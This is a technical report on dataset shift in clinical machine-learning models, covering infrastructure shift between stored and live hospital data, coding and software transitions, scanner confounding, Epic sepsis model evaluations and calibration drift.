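A clinical model receives a record of each patient, and that record can change even if the patient does not. If two hospitals treat identical patients but one stores temperatures in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, a fever alert set at 38 would work at the first and fire for every patient at the second. The model's input can be written as x = g(z), where z is the patient's true condition and g is the process that turns it into inputs, including the measuring device, the codes that staff use, the database and the program that extracts the data. A change in g can therefore change the joint distribution of x and the outcome y even when the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

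Sometimes g changes on a particular date, for example when a hospital buys new record software, and the change affects every later record. A hospital can also run two versions of g at once, where one produces the stored data that researchers use and the other produces the live data that a deployed model receives. A difference between stored and live data for the same cases is called *infrastructure shift*.

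### Two routes for one laboratory value

Otles and colleagues describe how data travel through the University of Michigan's hospital system. For example, when a nurse takes a blood sample to measure potassium, the laboratory files the result in its own computer system, separate from the main patient record. An interface then sends the result to both a research database and a set of tables that supply live models.

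A test result may have the same value in the live data and in data extracted later, while the information attached to it differs. The flag that marks a result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result itself, and the name of the test can change if the first result leads to further testing. A model that uses the flag may therefore run that evening without it. A researcher who extracts the same day's data a year later will see the flag and may be unable to tell that it was missing when the model ran.

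Other data take longer to reach the research database, usually between a day and a week, because software copies most of the patient record into an intermediate database each night and a second process passes it on at varying times. That is too slow for a model that makes daily predictions about patients in hospital, so the Michigan team built tables for medications, vital signs and locations with a delay of less than eight hours. Eight hours is a typical nursing shift, and staff may take that long to enter non-urgent information.

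A single live feed can update some data more often than others. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) describes a system at the University of California, Los Angeles, that updates its list of surgical patients every 15 minutes but extracts clinical variables only every six hours. A patient can therefore be on the list while the latest blood results are still missing.

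Staff also correct records after they are first entered. *Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* (2026) compared repeated snapshots of live records at Yale New Haven Health, taken weekly in 2024 and daily in 2025. Among demographic details, race and ethnicity changed most often, and discharge time and status remained unstable for several days. Researchers who train a model on stored records use the corrected versions, which a live model would not have had when making its prediction.

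### The Michigan study of a *C. difficile* model

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes bowel infections, often in hospital patients. The model that Otles and colleagues studied estimates each day how likely a patient is to test positive for it during the current stay. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, including medications, laboratory results, past diagnoses and locations in the hospital. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013–2017, of which 1,589 (0.9%) involved the infection.

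Researchers first tested the model on stored data for 25,341 hospital stays between July 2019 and June 2020, with 157 infections. From July 2020 to June 2021, they ran it on live data for 26,864 stays, with 188 infections, without showing the scores to clinical staff. They then ran the same model on data for those 26,864 stays extracted from the research database.

| Period | Source of the data | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score (95% interval) |
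|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 (0.744 to 0.815) | 0.163 (0.161 to 0.165) |
| 2020–21 | Research database, extracted later | 0.783 (0.755 to 0.815) | 0.186 (0.184 to 0.188) |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 (0.737 to 0.801) | 0.189 (0.186 to 0.191) |

The repeat extraction makes it possible to split the loss of performance in two. Let m be a measure for which higher is better. Then

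m(stored 2019–20) − m(live 2020–21) = [m(stored 2019–20) − m(stored 2020–21)] + [m(stored 2020–21) − m(live 2020–21)].

The result from the stored 2020–21 data cancels on the right-hand side of the equation. The bracket comparing two years of stored data is the temporal part of the gap, and the bracket comparing stored and live data for the same patients is the infrastructure part.

For AUROC, the equation gives 0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016. The model ranked patients slightly better on stored data in the second year, so the whole decline came from the live feed. For the Brier score, with the signs reversed, the equation gives 0.026 = 0.023 + 0.003, which means nearly all of the decline came from changes over time. Because the ranking of patients on stored data hardly changed, the worse Brier score mainly reflects worse calibration.

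### Did infrastructure dominate?

Otles and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the performance gap was primarily due to infrastructure shift, not temporal shift. As they acknowledge later in the paper, this holds for AUROC but not for the Brier score. It is also doubtful that there was a real AUROC gap, because the 95% interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes both no change and better performance in live use. The part of the gap attributed to infrastructure shift was not statistically significant either.

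The model's AUROC had earlier fallen from 0.794 on stored data from 2018–19 to 0.778 on stored data from 2019–20. This drop of 0.016 is the same size as the one the researchers attribute to the live feed, so a difference of this size can easily arise without a change from stored to live data.

Otles and colleagues resampled the stored and live datasets for 2020–21 separately. The two datasets contain the same patients, so most of the chance variation in who became infected affects both results equally. Resampling the same patients from both datasets at once would cancel much of this variation and probably give a narrower interval for the infrastructure part. The published results are compatible with no infrastructure effect on ranking, but do not rule out an effect of one or two hundredths.

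The Brier score worsened by too much between the two years of stored data to be chance, since the intervals do not overlap. However, the model was badly calibrated from the start. Its score in the first year was 0.163, whereas giving every patient the overall infection rate of 0.6% would have scored about 0.006. Because almost nobody was infected, a score of 0.163 implies that the typical predicted risk for an uninfected patient was around 40%, and this risk rose to about 43% in the second year. The predicted risks were high partly because the researchers scored each stay by its highest daily risk. The predictions could still be useful for ranking patients, but a hospital could not have read them as probabilities in either year.

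Higher scores can also lower the positive predictive value if the alarm threshold stays fixed. With a threshold chosen on 2018–19 data, this value fell from 3.6% on stored data to 2.6% on live data, although infections had become slightly more common.

### Where the two versions disagreed

For 77% of the model's inputs, the stored and live values differed on at least one day of one patient's stay, but only 20% of the inputs differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Patients' highest risk scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.9.

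The live system failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, after a fault delayed the admissions data between mid-December and February. For 46 patients, the live scores differed from those calculated on stored data by more than half the scale. In 41 of these cases the cause was probably missing predictions, because the patient was in hospital on many of the days when the system failed. A hospital that tested the model only on stored data would not have seen these failures, because the research database eventually received the delayed records.

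To find out which disagreements affected the ranking, Otles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the period up to 21 December 2020, in which the live AUROC was 0.769.

| Inputs replaced with stored values | AUROC afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
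| Medications during the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Past medications had the largest effect, which is surprising because they should be settled by the time of the prediction. However, some prescriptions from recent weeks had not yet reached the research database, so the live system had to combine the database's records with those in the newer tables. It also had to identify which earlier visits were hospital admissions, using codes that can change later. The laboratory results made almost no difference, despite their late flags. These changes are more vulnerable to chance than the overall gap because they cover less than half a year, so the order of the groups is more informative than the exact figures.

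Some of the disagreements were easy to fix. The record system sent the same location data down both routes, but a different program processed the data on each route, and the hospital could use one program for both. Disagreements that arise because staff revise the record are harder to remove. The team replaced medication orders with records of medication given, because doctors often cancel or change orders. This makes the inputs more stable, but information about a new drug reaches the model slightly later. Otles and colleagues also recommend keeping a history of what the database contained at each moment, so that developers can train on the data a live model would have received.

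### Later comparisons of stored and live data

Infrastructure shift can also change which of two models looks better. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) studied planned operations at three London hospital sites. They built a smaller model with 31 routine inputs, such as the type of surgery and blood results, and a larger one with 38, including answers from the patient's assessment before surgery. Each model estimated whether a patient would need intensive care, and the researchers combined these estimates to forecast how many beds each site would need the next day.

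They tested both models on 5,799 stored cases from 2023, then on 710 live cases over three weeks in April and May 2024. They also tested the hospitals' existing method, which counts the intensive-care beds that staff have already requested. The table shows the root mean square error, which measures the typical daily error in beds and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Site and data | Smaller model | Larger model | Existing bookings |
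|---|---|---|---|
| A, stored | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| A, live | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| B, stored | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| B, live | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| C, stored | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| C, live | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

On stored data, the larger model matched or beat the smaller one at every site, and the existing bookings did best. On live data, the smaller model beat the larger one at every site and beat the bookings at sites A and C. Hunter and colleagues attribute the difference to the assessment and booking fields, which were 85–95% complete in the stored data but only 45–55% complete in the live data. Staff often filled them in too late for a forecast made the day before surgery. A hospital that relied on the stored results would have concluded that it needed neither model.

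The live test lasted only three weeks, which was too short to calculate intervals for the bed forecasts. A smaller share of patients was admitted to intensive care in the live period (11.4% instead of 16.5%), so changes over time may account for some of the difference. Extracting the same three weeks again later, as the Michigan team did with its live year, would separate the effect of these changes from that of missing fields. Even so, missing fields are a convincing explanation for the reversal, because only the larger model depended on them.

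Other recent models have lost little or no performance when moved to live data. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deployed at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. Its AUROC was 0.77 on live data and 0.76 on stored data, even though some differences in the inputs remained and an update to the record software changed the names of medications. But the interval around the live AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.87, so the study could have missed a substantial decline.

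A sepsis system in San Diego gave a similar result. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) reports that it caught 70.8% of cases during six weeks of live use in 2024, compared with 72.1% in stored data, and that its positive predictive value rose from 52.9% to 58.2%. By contrast, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) reports that its system, which searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment, performed worse on 884 live notes in 2025. The paper attributes the decline to changes over time in documentation and the mix of cases. Comparing old stored data with new live data cannot establish this by itself, because the difference combines the effects of changes over time and of differences in data infrastructure.

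These studies suggest that infrastructure shift is a serious risk for models that depend on fields completed late, and a smaller one for models whose inputs are ready on time. Too few comparisons exist to say how large the effect usually is.

### When a hospital replaces its record software

The temporal part in the Michigan equation includes changes in how data are recorded, as well as changes in patients and their care. If a hospital replaces its record software between the two years, the new format appears in both the stored and the live data for the second year, so the infrastructure part could be zero even if the model fails completely.

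The Boston hospital switched from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the effect using the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Their models used seven demographic details and 181 laboratory results and vital signs to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care or stay there for more than three days.

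The new software used different numerical codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. In 2008, item 211 became blank for every patient, and a model trained on the old codes had not learned to use item 220045. A model that relied on the raw codes therefore lost all the recoded measurements, although Finlayson and colleagues' supplement describes the change as subtly altering how the hospital recorded identical measurements.

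Nestor and colleagues tested four kinds of model on data from each year from 2003 onwards, training them on all earlier years. They then repeated the experiment after grouping the 181 codes into 68 clinical categories. For example, one category combined the old and new codes for heart rate, and another combined three old codes for white blood cell count with the new one. They converted the values in each category to the same unit and averaged them. For predictions of death, the table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

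| Model | Raw codes | Clinical categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (a collection of decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance fell rapidly when the software changed, and most models did not recover quickly even when their training data included records from the new system. Grouping the codes did not change the patients or their treatment, so the performance it restored must have been lost because of how the data were represented. Grouping also leaves fewer blanks, which helps a little even when the software stays the same. But in a test on randomly mixed years, it raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.86, far too little to explain why the largest fall shrank from 0.29 to 0.06.

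For long stays, the random forest's largest fall shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods were less reliable than the clinical categories. A standard technique for compressing the inputs did worse than the raw codes, and grouping the codes by the medical terms in their descriptions helped only some of the models. However, experts must build the clinical categories for each database, and averaging discards distinctions that may matter, such as whether a glucose value came from a finger prick or a laboratory sample.

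### New codes for the same diseases

In October 2015 the United States replaced its ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only about 5% of the old codes had an exact equivalent. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) tracked the effect monthly in insurance claims from 2010 to 2017. Finlayson and colleagues cite this study, although its 18 million people were under 65 and included children as well as adults.

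Researchers and insurers usually group such codes into broader categories, and the size of the jump in October 2015 depended on the grouping. In a system of 127 categories that the government uses to adjust payments to insurers, 15.7% of categories immediately rose or fell by 20% or more. In another government system, with 282 categories, the figure was 16.3%. None of the 19 broad chapters of the World Health Organization's classification changed by that much. The commonly quoted figure of one in six therefore applies to the two more detailed systems.

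The choice of grouping can create a false change, as happened with heart attacks. The recorded rate rose by 131.5% in the payment system but did not change meaningfully in the other detailed system. The payment system had begun to count a type of heart attack that the other system had always included. If a model used the payment category as an input, the risk it had learned for that category might no longer be right, because the category now covered a different mix of patients. By the definitions used earlier, this is concept shift, even though neither the disease nor its treatment had changed.

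Some effects appeared after the first month. Ellis and colleagues found that doctors seldom used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 but used them more widely in 2017. The software in which doctors look up codes can also influence which ones they choose. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (2019) found little change in seven of eight categories of mental illness, but a false decline in recorded psychosis at ten health systems. It warns that the search terms linked to each code can alone change how common a diagnosis appears.

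Using the broad chapters may not avoid most of the problem, even though the chapters are stable. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) grouped the diagnoses and procedures in hospital records into chapters before training a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict death. The change to ICD-10 was still a major source of shift, and models trained on one side of it performed worse on data from the other. But the study could date each admission only to within about a year, so other changes around the same time may have contributed.

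### X-ray machines as an accidental clue

Images contain traces of the machine that made them. If disease is more common among patients scanned on one machine than on another, a model can use those traces to predict disease, as the model in the melanoma example used the surgeons' ink. Suppose an emergency department's scanner takes 1,000 hip X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture, and an outpatient clinic's scanner takes another 1,000, of which ten show one. A model that recognised only the scanner would have an AUROC of 0.72. If the hospital then bought the same new scanner for both departments, the traces would no longer distinguish the two groups of patients, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

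In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) searched 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture, for clues about how they were taken. From the images alone, their method identified the scanner model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding, but detected fractures with an AUROC of only 0.78. Without the images, a model using only details of the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

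To find out what the fracture detector relied on, the researchers tested it on fracture-free X-rays chosen to resemble those with fractures in other respects.

| How the comparison X-rays were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all recorded patient details | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient details and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

When cases were matched on both patient details and hospital procedures, the detector did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Finlayson and colleagues cite the study as an example of a model that relied on particular scanners and technicians, but the result supports the broader claim that the detector relied on some combination of patient details and hospital procedures. Badgeley and colleagues did not match on the scanner alone, so the experiment does not show how much performance the model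 would have lost if the hospital had replaced its scanners.

Not every fracture detector has this weakness. When the researchers repeated the test on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer details for matching these patients, so some clues may have remained. But a detector that performs almost perfectly on matched patients must be using something closely related to the fracture itself, so a new scanner would reduce its accuracy mainly if it changed how the bones appeared in the image.

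## Changes in patients, disease and behaviour

A model can also fail when the record software works and the data are accurate, because the patients, their diseases or their behaviour have changed. These changes affect some performance measures sooner than others. Within weeks, a new disease can double the share of patients who trigger an alarm. Slower changes, such as better treatment, tend to worsen a model's calibration while its AUROC hardly changes, although some models' AUROC also falls.

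The Epic Sepsis Model became a well-known example of dataset shift after events at the University of Michigan early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers there also found that the model performed poorly on pre-pandemic data, and some accounts confuse this finding with the dataset shift.

### A poor result from before the pandemic

More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, a logistic regression. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

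Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). It flagged the other 843, so only about 12% of the alarms were correct. Only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model seldom identified a case that doctors had overlooked.

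The pandemic cannot explain these results, because the last patient entered hospital months before COVID-19 reached Michigan. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, instead pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and left out scores the model produced after a clinician had acted.

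The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a model ranked patients at random until a doctor ordered antibiotics, then moved the treated patients to the top. If doctors had treated 60% of the septic patients, and nobody else, by the time of scoring, the AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It would be 0.5 if scores from after treatment were excluded. The real model was better than this one, but the example shows that the choice of scores can change the result even when the patients are the same.

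P and Q did differ under the statistical definition, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined y differently. But that difference existed from the first day of use, so monitoring the hospital's data for changes would not have revealed it. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

Epic objected that the study had set the alarm threshold too low, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the objection does not affect the 0.63. The wide variation in results elsewhere is a stronger reason for caution. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for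 the first version's AUROC in external tests.

### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had really risen at Michigan and three other health systems. They used live scores from November 2019 to April 2020, lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

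| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first six weeks shown, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the usual 953 alerts a day, or 14% of patients. On that assumption, cancelled operations account for less than half of the rise in the alert rate from 9% to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or who had an illness that raised their scores.

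Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave of the pandemic died or needed intensive care, so higher scores in those weeks may have reflected real danger. Pausing the alerts could still have been the right decision, because even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

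*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, goes further and calls the alerts spurious. Singh, who chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, co-wrote the letter. It first attributes the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, then says that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first is covariate shift, and the second, a change in what a fever implies, is concept shift.

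The hospital could tell the two apart by comparing patients who had the same inputs before and during the pandemic. The proportion who developed sepsis would have stayed the same if only the mix of patients had changed, and fallen if fever had become weaker evidence of sepsis. This comparison needs outcomes as well as alerts, and neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study includes outcomes.

The answer also depends on the definition of sepsis. If sepsis is organ failure caused by any infection, many severe cases of COVID-19 qualify, and an alert for such a patient is correct. The same alert is false if the model is meant to find bacterial infections that need antibiotics. Concept shift is a plausible explanation for what the nurses saw, but the published figures show only that there were more alerts.

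The DHInsights article confuses the two Michigan findings. It describes the study of 2018–2019 hospitalisations, then claims that the researchers blamed the pandemic for a shift in the data. By the Michigan team's measurements, the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2019, but readers of the article would conclude that a good model had deteriorated in 2020.

### Later evaluations of the Epic model

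According to the letter, Michigan's committee decommissioned the model, but the decision was not permanent. The 2026 validation study described at the start of this report covers Michigan from November 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four health systems in the study used the first version to trigger alerts until they installed the second.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in at least one other setting after the height of the pandemic. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. Within a six-hour window, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

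Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis based on organ failure. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, so a difference in patients cannot explain the second version's better results. Across the four health systems, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second 0.82 to 0.92. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the first version's alarms were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in definitions, because the researchers evaluated both versions against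 the definition that the second was trained to predict.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Portland, 35 in Cleveland and 37 in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than expected, even though the model ranks patients well at both.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 study's data run from August 2023 to March 2025, so they do not show how the second version would perform under a change as abrupt as the one in spring 2020.

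### Why calibration can fail while the ranking survives

Most changes in medicine are slower than a pandemic. Suppose that a patient's risk was p when developers collected their data, so that the odds were p/(1 − p), and that better care has since multiplied every patient's odds by the same number c. The new risk is

p′ = cp / (1 − p + cp).

A patient with a higher p also has a higher p′, so the ranking of patients does not change. But a model that still predicts p will give every patient the wrong probability. The table shows what happens when every patient's odds halve.

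| Predicted risk | True risk after the odds halve |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 42.9% |

If doctors offer a treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, they will now offer it to patients whose true risk is 5.3%. Patients whose true risk is 10% have a predicted risk of 18%, so everyone with a prediction between 10% and 18% is offered a treatment they would not be offered if the predictions were accurate.

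Prior-probability shift changes patients' risks without changing how patients rank by risk. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of the outcome are the overall odds times a factor that depends only on P(x | y). If the disease becomes rarer and P(x | y) stays the same, every patient's odds fall in the same proportion, and AUROC does not change. A treatment that halves everyone's odds while the mix of inputs stays the same also preserves the ranking, but it can change AUROC slightly because it changes which patients make up the groups with and without the outcome.

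The repair is simple when c is the same for everyone. Logistic regression adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds, so subtracting ln 2, or about 0.69, from each total would correct the whole table.

A model ranks patients less accurately when their odds of the outcome change by different amounts. If doctors give a new drug only to high-risk patients, someone whose risk was 30% may now have a risk of 8%, lower than an untreated patient's 10%. A model without information about the drug will still rank the treated patient higher. Subtracting a constant from every prediction cannot correct this, because it leaves the order unchanged.

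Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than ranking to differences between places and periods. One of their examples is a model that predicts death in patients hospitalised with COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In a new group, its AUROC should fall between 0.63 and 0.87, but the number of deaths could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

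A later thyroid-cancer model shows the same contrast at a single new site. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an AUROC of nearly 0.90 there, but the number of patients who had the outcome was only 61% of the number the model predicted. Both examples compare different places, so they support the general point about calibration more than any claim about change over time.

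### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Sharon Davis (2017) compared seven methods for predicting acute kidney injury in patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, including several forms of regression, a random forest and a neural network. She trained all the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them, unchanged, on each of the next nine years.

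Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report that the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% in 2003 to 6.2% in 2012. The AUROC of models predicting these injuries stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. If the patients' inputs had stayed the same, a model that was right on average in 2003 would have predicted about 24% too many cases by 2012.

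The inputs changed as patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which should have raised the number of injuries. Since the number fell, the risk for a patient with a given record had probably fallen by more than the overall rate. This also fits van Amsterdam's argument, because a new mix of patients alone should have affected AUROC more than calibration.

The random forest and the neural network lost less calibration than the regressions. Davis found that all the models overestimated risk as the injury rate fell, and that their performance differed when the relationships between the inputs and the outcome changed. She concluded that hospitals should check and update regression models more often than the other kinds.

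Her work on a second outcome, death within 30 days, complicates that advice. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) trained seven kinds of model on 2006 admissions to the same hospital system and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. The models' ability to rank patients by risk again remained stable, while their calibration again deteriorated. But according to the thesis, one form of logistic regression that penalises large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest.

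Other researchers have found regression more stable. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions that measured the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. On later patients, the slope was about 1 for logistic regression but 0.88 to 0.93 for random forests and another tree-based method, whose predictions were therefore too extreme.

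The two findings are compatible, because a model can have a perfect calibration slope and still overestimate risk on average. They also concern different outcomes and hospitals. A hospital can't judge from the type of model how long the predicted risks will remain accurate.

### Better treatment and older patients

Heart surgery provides a clearer case of concept shift. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after a heart operation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study that compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the formula predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%.

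The formula did not change, so its average prediction could rise only because the patients' inputs had changed. Patients were older, for example, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. If patients with the same inputs had still faced the same risk, the death rate should have risen roughly in proportion, to about 5.6%, but it was half that. The researchers cite improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and care after the operation, which may also have made surgeons more willing to accept frail patients.

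AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the decade without declining steadily, while the ratio of predicted to actual deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7. An annual check of how well the formula ranked patients by risk would therefore have missed its growing overestimate. Comparing the average prediction with the actual death rate would have revealed the overestimate from the beginning.

A similar decline in risk affected models for people who have not yet had heart disease. In 2020 Pate, van Staa and Emsley assessed how far falling rates of cardiovascular disease in England could leave risk predictions miscalibrated. Finlayson and colleagues cite this work in their supplement as evidence that significant miscalibration had developed over time, and write that the adoption of statins best explains it. Wider statin use causes concept shift if the model has no input for it, because the same age and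 blood pressure now imply a lower risk than before. If the model's inputs include statin use and it has learned the drugs' effect correctly, only the mix of inputs changes.

Ranking did decline in a large study of English health records. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, compared models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over the next five years. The models were three established statistical formulas, three random forests and BEHRT, a neural network that reads a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in order. To measure the effect of change over time, the researchers trained all the models on patients assessed up to 2000 and tested them on patients assessed between 2000 and 2010.

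Every model's AUROC fell as the gap between training and test grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. Calibration also worsened, most for heart failure, the only one of the three conditions whose incidence had changed substantially. BEHRT remained the most accurate model throughout, although it and the random forests lost more of their original performance than the statistical formulas did.

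Li and colleagues suspect, by elimination, that concept shift was largely responsible for the decline, because the inputs other than blood pressure and smoking had changed little. But they measured changes in each input separately, so they could have missed changes in how the inputs combine. Another weakness is that they excluded anyone who left the records within five years without having the disease, which removed about two-thirds of the people eligible for the heart-failure analysis. If the share of such people varied from year to year, the disease could appear to become more or less common when it had not.

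The researchers also tested the models on three regions of northern England that they had left out of the training data. For heart failure, BEHRT's AUROC dropped from 0.954 to 0.909. The AUROC of QRISK3, the best of the statistical formulas, dropped less, from 0.895 to 0.883. The researchers advise against calling this overfitting, because an overfitted model would also have done badly on held-out patients from the original regions.

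Li and colleagues then retrained the models every year. This kept AUROC within two percentage points but hardly improved calibration. They conclude that updating can correct concept shift but not prior-probability shift. That conclusion seems too general. A model trained entirely on recent patients would learn the recent frequency of a disease, but a model that predicts heart failure over five years can't be trained this way, because it takes five years to learn whether a patient developed the disease in that time. The model tested on patients from 2005–2006 had therefore learned only from patients assessed before 2000, including some from the 1980s. Sepsis models face a much shorter delay, since their outcomes are known within days.

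### When people change what they search for

Patients' behaviour can change faster than medicine does. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues describe the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which publicity about a celebrity led more people to seek genetic testing for breast cancer. Suppose a clinic normally tests 100 people a month and finds a harmful mutation in 20 of them. After a news story, another 200 people come, mostly without affected relatives, and four of them have a mutation. The share of people tested who have a mutation falls from 20% to 8%. A model that uses each person's family history may still predict the right risks, but one that has learned only the clinic's earlier 20% rate will overestimate the risk for most of the new arrivals.

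Google Flu Trends is the best-known case outside the clinic. It estimated the level of influenza in the United States from counts of the terms people searched for on Google. It at first appeared highly accurate, but it missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic of 2009 and later overestimated flu by a wide margin.

Finlayson and colleagues base their account of Google's flu model on *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues. The model relied too heavily on simple seasonal patterns and made too little use of other public data. Flu usually comes in winter, so a search term that people use every winter can track flu well even if it has nothing to do with illness. Testing the model on another ordinary winter would not expose this weakness. The model missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

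Reliance on the calendar explains the missed pandemic better than it explains why the estimates grew steadily worse and ended up too high. The dispute over the later errors concerns how much each of three causes contributed:

- Overfitting. With a very large number of search terms to choose from and only a few past flu seasons, some terms will match the old figures by chance.
- Changed searching. If alarming news leads healthy people to look up flu symptoms, the same number of searches implies less flu than before. This is concept shift.
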